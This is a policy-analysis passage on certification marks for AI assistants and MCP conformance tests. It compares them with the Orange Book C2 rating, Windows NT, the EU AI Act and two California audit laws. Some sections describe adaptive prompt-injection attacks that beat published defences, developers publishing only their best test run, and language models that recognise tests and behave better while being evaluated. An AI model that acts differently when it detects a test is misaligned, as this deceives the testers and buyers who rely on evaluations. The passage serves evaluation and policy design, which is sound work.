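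Even 11,700 random trials would reveal little about the risk from a skilled attacker, because she does not choose her e-mails at random. If the tester's collection contains 10,000 wordings, of which ten always work on the assistant and the rest never do, the failure rate is 0.1% and the assistant has a 74% chance of passing 300 random trials. The attacker can practise on her own copy of the assistant, as Roche practised on a cheap smart card. She would need about 1,000 random tries on average to find a wording that works, and could then use it successfully on every victim the first time. She may also invent a wording that is not in the collection, which no number of random draws from it could reveal.

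*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks on language models. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The better test is therefore to have skilled people try to break the assistant in a fixed amount of time and report how hard it was. Smart card evaluators already do this, scoring attacks by the time, skill and equipment they require. Such tests are expensive, though, and two teams may reach different results. They also lack the simple pass or fail result that makes conformance tests easy to repeat and compare.

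### How buyers read the C2 rating

The Orange Book is also the best precedent for the third premise. Its class C2 became the usual rating for commercial operating systems. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, a guide for customers, lists the main features of C2. Users can decide who else may see their data, nobody can recover a file another user has deleted, and the system identifies each user and records what they did. These features are useful, but C2 involved little checking of how well the vendor had built them. The security engineer Richard Smith described the class as mostly about functionality, with minimal concern for assurance (Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*).

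The National Computer Security Center, the part of the NSA that ran the evaluations, saw C2 as a first step towards higher classes, but few vendors went further. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner counts 12 C2 evaluations by 1990, and his yearly figures add up to 32 by 1998. According to ITPro Today's *In Defense of C2*, some businesses also adopted C2 as their own security standard, and Microsoft and Novell used it as a selling point.

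Windows NT shows how a narrow rating was taken to cover a whole family of products. According to Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998), version 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995 as a standalone system, and the evaluators did not examine its networking. The official list named only three hardware platforms. Ed Curry, a former Microsoft contractor, complained to the US Defense Secretary that agencies had since bought possibly millions of copies of later, unrated versions. The Navy had already made one of these, NT 4.0, its standard operating system.

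Curry accused Microsoft of deliberately misleading the government. Microsoft denied it and pointed out that its website stated which version had the rating. Curry had a grievance because Microsoft had ended his contract and his laboratory later closed. His claims about the company's motives therefore need more support than his word. But Microsoft agreed that only version 3.5 met the C2 requirements at the time.

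NT 4.0 obtained its own C2 rating in 1999. Microsoft (1999) announced this together with a FIPS 140-1 validation of the cryptographic services in Windows 95, Windows 98, Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000. It told customers they now had "formal, third-party verification of the security" of all four systems. But for Windows 95 and 98, the new verification covered only the cryptographic services. Navy guidance had recommended avoiding both systems because they lacked C2-level security features.

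Microsoft's customer guide was more exact, limiting the NT 4.0 rating to one service pack with one extra patch, four models of Compaq server and six configurations. Microsoft also argued that the rating mattered to customers who would never use those configurations, because outside experts had read the source code. That is partly fair, since finding a flaw in shared code helps everyone who uses it, but a customer with different hardware and settings still could not know which of the evaluators' conclusions applied.

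Lipner thinks the C2 rating may have raised the minimum standard, because most major vendors sought it and its features are common today, although he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. A panelist at the National Research Council's workshop therefore went a little too far in recalling that with C2, "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". But Lipner also writes that once independent researchers began to expose flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products proved no better under attack than others. He gives no figures for this, so it rests on his judgement as someone who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure development programme.

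Nobody seems to have studied how buyers interpret MCP test results, so the third premise is only a prediction for AI interfaces. There is good reason to doubt it, because the people who look up an SDK's tier are mostly developers, who can read the test suite themselves. No government requires a particular tier, whereas a purchasing rule required C2.

A similar rule for AI interfaces could quickly change who reads conformance results. Buyers use ratings because they cannot examine products themselves. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes purchasers relying on independent evaluations to check vendors' security claims. If a purchasing department had to buy "conformant" assistants, its staff would probably compare marks without reading the list of excluded tests.

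The project could make the mark much less likely to be misread by wording it "Passed MCP protocol tests, July 2026 edition; no security evaluation" instead of "MCP Compliant". It could also forbid companies from displaying an SDK's mark on products built with that SDK, but finding and pursuing offenders would take money and lawyers. A mark that states its limits is also worth less in advertising, so fewer developers might bother to earn it.

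### What a mark could be worth in court or to a regulator

The law can encourage people to misread a certificate by attaching legal benefits to it. The EU AI Act, for example, sets requirements, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, for high-risk AI systems such as some that select job applicants. Developers may meet these requirements by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Agent Liability EU (2026) explains that the standards are voluntary but that conforming to them creates a presumption of compliance. In practice, a regulator who doubts a conforming system has to show what is wrong with it.

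Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Under Article 42, some European cybersecurity certificates can create a similar presumption for the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only for those the certificate covers. The EUCC, the European scheme based on the Common Criteria, is the kind of scheme that could qualify. Somebody still has to compare the certificate with the requirements line by line.

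The MCP suite is not a harmonised standard, so passing it creates no presumption of conformity. The European Commission found a lack of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, as well as delays in designating the bodies that assess conformity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the high-risk duties, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. According to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these fixed delays replaced a Commission proposal that would have tied the start to readiness. The duties could therefore begin before all the standards are ready. Developers would then look for other evidence, and a well-known interface mark might get more weight than it deserves.

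As a further safeguard, Article 82 of the Act lets authorities order corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk. This is sensible because conformity does not guarantee safety, but an authority has to notice the risk first.

California came close to giving certificates much greater legal force. Its law SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations that assess AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions of the bill, and the effect of certification changed twice. Suppose a certified AI system controls the heating in a building, makes a mistake, and burst pipes flood a shop. The shop's owner sues the developer:

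| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate in the shop owner's case |
|---|---|
| First AI version | A defence to liability, if the system was certified when the damage happened |
| Later amendment | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the owner proves otherwise |
| Final law | An audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

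The earlier versions would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, which was presumably the purpose, but also a strong reason to find a lenient certifier. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, removes most of that danger. It requires no developer to undergo an audit and includes a statement that the state does not endorse any AI system. However, these changes also leave developers with less to gain from volunteering.

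A less noticeable amendment could make audits easier to misread. Under an earlier definition, a covered audit assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition covers "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor can now confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its assistant, and need not attack the assistant to do so. A judge or customer who hears that a system has had an "AI safety audit" may assume that someone tested it by attacking it.

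California's companion law, AB 1405, deals more directly with what an audit leaves out. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells covered AI audits in the state must register. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's limits, including matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in the evidence. This description would have helped readers of the C2 announcements.

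But the auditor has to give this report only to the company it audited, and the law does not require the company to publish it. Customers may see only that a registered auditor was involved. Auditors must display their registration numbers on advertisements, which some readers could mistake for official approval, although the state's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. Requiring companies to publish at least the statement of limits would be an easy improvement, as long as they could remove details that help attackers.

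Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of the final registry.

A pass in the MCP suite would not count as an audit under either Californian law. AB 1405 covers auditors who assess an AI system for somebody else, whereas SDK maintainers test their own libraries. A hired auditor could still cite the pass as evidence, and the statement of limits should then make clear how little of the assistant the pass covers.

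### Systems that change after the test

Taiwan's ministry issued some certified cards in the wrong mode, and Target was breached within months of passing an assessment. An AI assistant can change much faster than an identity card or a retailer's network. The model's provider may update it, a server's operator may rewrite a tool's description, and the user may connect another server. Users choosing three servers from a list of 50 popular ones can make 19,600 combinations, more than any tester will examine.

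The fourth premise is therefore true of assistants, but AI interfaces have a considerable advantage over the older regimes. Developers can run the public MCP suite automatically at every release, whereas a cryptographic module can wait many months in NIST's queue. If a patch breaks a protocol rule, the maintainers can find out before they publish it. For an SDK, this largely removes the conflict between staying tested and staying up to date.

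For an assistant, the mark would have to name the version of the application, the model and the connected tools, and lapse when any of them changed. Software could enforce part of this by checking a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text of a tool's description changes. If a user approved a weather tool and its operator later added an instruction to the description, the fingerprint would no longer match and the application would suspend the tool.

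However, the fingerprint would also change if the operator corrected a spelling mistake. Users who get a warning every few days will soon approve everything. Fingerprints also do not help with a model that runs on its provider's computers, because the application cannot inspect it. The provider would have to announce every update, which it may not want to do.

Repeating the behavioural tests would be the larger expense. If an assistant changed every week and each change required 11,700 trials at a dollar each, the yearly bill would be about $600,000. Urgent security patches should not have to wait for these trials, or the mark would recreate the problem that OpenSSL had in 2007. The mark could stay provisionally valid for a few days after a patch, although it would then cover some untested code.

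### Developers who run their own tests

The fifth premise describes current practice fairly well. The BuggyCart experiment showed how much a hired assessor can let through, and SDK maintainers do not need to hire one because they run the MCP tests themselves. Developers of most types of high-risk system listed in the EU AI Act may also assess their own conformity.

Outsiders can rerun the public MCP suite and expose a false score, so self-testing is much less dangerous. This protection is weaker when results depend on chance. Suppose a mark allows three failures in 300 trials, a rate of 1%. An assistant that fails 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing. If its developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to about 55%. An outsider who repeated the test and counted six failures would not prove that the developer lied, because the published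 result came from a real run.

Developers could prevent suspicion by registering each test run in advance and publishing all of them. This takes little effort, but it works only if somebody can detect secret practice runs, and nobody outside the developer can do that when the assistant is hosted on the developer's own servers.

California's new rules instead restrict the relationship between the auditor and the company. Under SB 813, a designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. If the allegations against Delve are true, the ban on judging one's own work targets the right problem. Licensed accountants count as meeting these independence rules if they follow their profession's standards,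 so the law may add little where accountants sign the reports, as they do for SOC 2.

A flat fee also leaves testers hoping for repeat business. Random re-testing by an independent body would be a stronger remedy, as it would for PCI scans, but for assistants the body would need tests that the developers have not seen. It would also need steady funding, access to the products, and a way to settle disputes with developers who object to failing a secret test.

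### Models that recognise tests

Most software does not detect whether a test program or a customer is using it, but a dishonest developer can add that ability. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer could cheat on the MCP suite similarly, by writing software that detects the suite's sample tools. This is risky when the source code is public, as it usually is for SDKs.

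Language models can recognise tests even if nobody intends them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both humans and models found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent using tools, which is the situation that matters for AI interfaces.

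A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well once it had. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. These tests examined the model's conduct rather than its resistance to prompt injection, so the effect on an interface test could be smaller or larger.

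Even a moderate effect could mislead a tester. Suppose an assistant recognises 80% of tests and obeys no hidden instructions in those, but obeys 2% of them otherwise. A tester would measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the real one. The chance that the assistant obeys none in 300 trials would rise from 0.2% to about 30%. Any upper limit calculated from such a result would apply only to the assistant's behaviour in tests, while attackers would target it in ordinary use.

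The current MCP suite largely avoids this problem because it tests clients, servers and SDKs without a model. The problem would become serious for any mark that covered a complete assistant's behaviour. Publishing the test e-mails would make it worse, because developers could train the model on them, even accidentally while gathering text from the internet.

Testers could make tests harder to recognize by building cases from real mail and calendars, or by planting harmless instructions during ordinary use. Using real data raises privacy problems, and planting instructions requires the consent of users, who might then behave differently. Fresh, secret cases would also help, but they would lose the main advantage that public tests have over the older regimes, which is that outsiders can rerun them.

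A certification mark could handle the two kinds of test separately. The protocol tests could stay public, since having seen a malformed message before doesn't help a server reject it. Behavioural tests could come from a secret pool, and the testers could publish each batch when they retire it so that outsiders can check the earlier results. Someone would have to keep writing new tests, and developers and buyers would have to trust whoever held each batch until it was published.
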